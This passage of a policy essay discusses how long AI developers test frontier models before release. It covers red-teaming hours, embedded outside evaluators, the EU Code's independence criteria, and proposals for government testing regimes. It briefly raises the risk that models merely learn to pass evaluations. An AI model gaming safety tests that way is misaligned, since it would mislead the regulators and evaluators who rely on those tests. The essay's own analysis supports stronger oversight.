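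In this model, only the total number of expert hours matters, so a company could make up for a short testing window by hiring more people. In practice, ten people can try ten times as many jailbreaks in a day as one person, but they still have to wait for results before they can learn from them. Extra hours also don't help if all the testers are looking for the wrong thing.

Developers could set testing periods with less guesswork by recording how many hours of work came before each serious finding. If serious findings had nearly stopped by the end of the period, that would be decent evidence that it was long enough for the methods used. If testers were still finding serious problems on the last day, the developer should keep testing. The o3 system card gave only the total hours for biological red-teaming, which doesn't show whether findings were slowing down.

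### The costs of delay

Each month of testing delays access to a model that might help people. OpenAI made this argument about cybersecurity in September 2026, citing its president Greg Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which the best models can help defenders repair important systems before attackers have equally powerful ones. Other developers' models, including open ones, will catch up, so the window closes whether or not OpenAI releases anything.

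This is a good argument against withholding a strong hacking model from everyone, but a weaker one against delaying its public release. A developer can give defenders early access while testing continues, much as OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of trusted partners. In the same piece, OpenAI wrote that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". Its 2025 framework had started with the pace of releases and looked for tests fast enough to match it.

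A mandatory wait could also backfire. If the period starts when a developer submits a finished model, competing developers have a reason to submit sooner and stop improving their models, and the public could get a less polished model after the same wait. Allowing safety fixes during the period would help. Requiring models to meet a demanding standard before release would also help, because a developer would then gain little by submitting a bad model early.

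A minimum testing period also has to cover the companies that would otherwise compete by testing less. If it binds only some of them, the careful ones are still at a disadvantage. Adler expected that if the EU's Code had real force, many companies would lobby against it, refuse to sign or withhold some products from Europe.

### Evaluators inside the company

A guaranteed month is of little use to testers who have a single slow connection, no working tools and no right to publish. Lawrence Chan told Axios that short windows and limited access both stem from testing being voluntary. If so, a minimum period would lengthen the window without addressing the cause, and companies could still restrict testers in other ways.

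Continuous access avoids some of these problems. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Embedded evaluators, such as Apollo's team at OpenAI, can set up their tools before the final model exists, watch how a behaviour develops and investigate strange results without asking for more time. This suits tests that require familiarity with the model, and could catch problems before staff start using it widely.

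Working inside a company can make evaluators more dependent on it. The EU's Code counts evaluators as independent only if they have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and are free from its control over their conclusions. An embedded team that relies on the company for pay, computers and information might not qualify. It would help if their agreements with the company guaranteed that they could publish unwelcome conclusions and barred the company from ending their access early because of what they found.

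Adler has argued for outside checks as well as a minimum testing period. In the interview, he said he wanted governments or an international body to verify that companies' safety reasoning makes sense. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, argues for rigorous third-party assessment of leading developers' safety and security practices.

### Government testing before release

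Several proposals in 2026 would have given governments a larger role in testing. OpenAI published a plan for national rules. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which approves a new type of aircraft when the manufacturer has shown that it meets safety standards, however long that takes. If AI testing worked the same way, a developer with faster methods could finish sooner, but it would have to convince the regulator that the methods worked.

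A minimum testing period requires standards and people able to apply them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's plan for describing preemption, under which federal law would override state laws, in far more detail than measurement methods, thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. Under the plan, companies would get relief from state laws quickly, while the tests meant to replace those laws might take years to build.

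The commentator Potarazu raised a similar problem with a 30-day review period. He thought the length mattered less than whether reviewers understood what they were testing, and warned that without expertise and sound methods the review could become a "symbolic gesture". The warning is fair, but the length still matters when reviewers have expertise, as Apollo's experience with Astra shows.

A bill from the US congressman Sam Liccardo would reward developers for making safer models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would define the best safety practices for each category of risk, and developers with safer models could avoid the complicated mix of state liability laws. This could make careful testing profitable, but such a large reward would also give companies a strong reason to optimise for whatever the centre measured. The centre would need private tests,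 and staff who read the transcripts, to distinguish safer models from those that had only learned to pass.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes an option for a much longer waiting period, which would apply to the use of models inside companies. Developers could use a model to automate AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The delay is mainly meant to slow AI-driven progress, but it would also give third parties time to study a model before it helped build its successors. It would not by itself lengthen testing before a public release.

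The online proposal *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* deals most directly with claims that testing has become faster. It would give a regulator six months each year to evaluate models of a new size, and rival companies would get limited access to try to demonstrate unsafe behaviour. Models that passed could go on sale at the end of December. If none passed, the regulator would postpone the next increase in size. The six months could shrink if evaluations could "reliably be done more quickly", so a developer that wanted a shorter wait would first need evidence that the faster tests were reliable.
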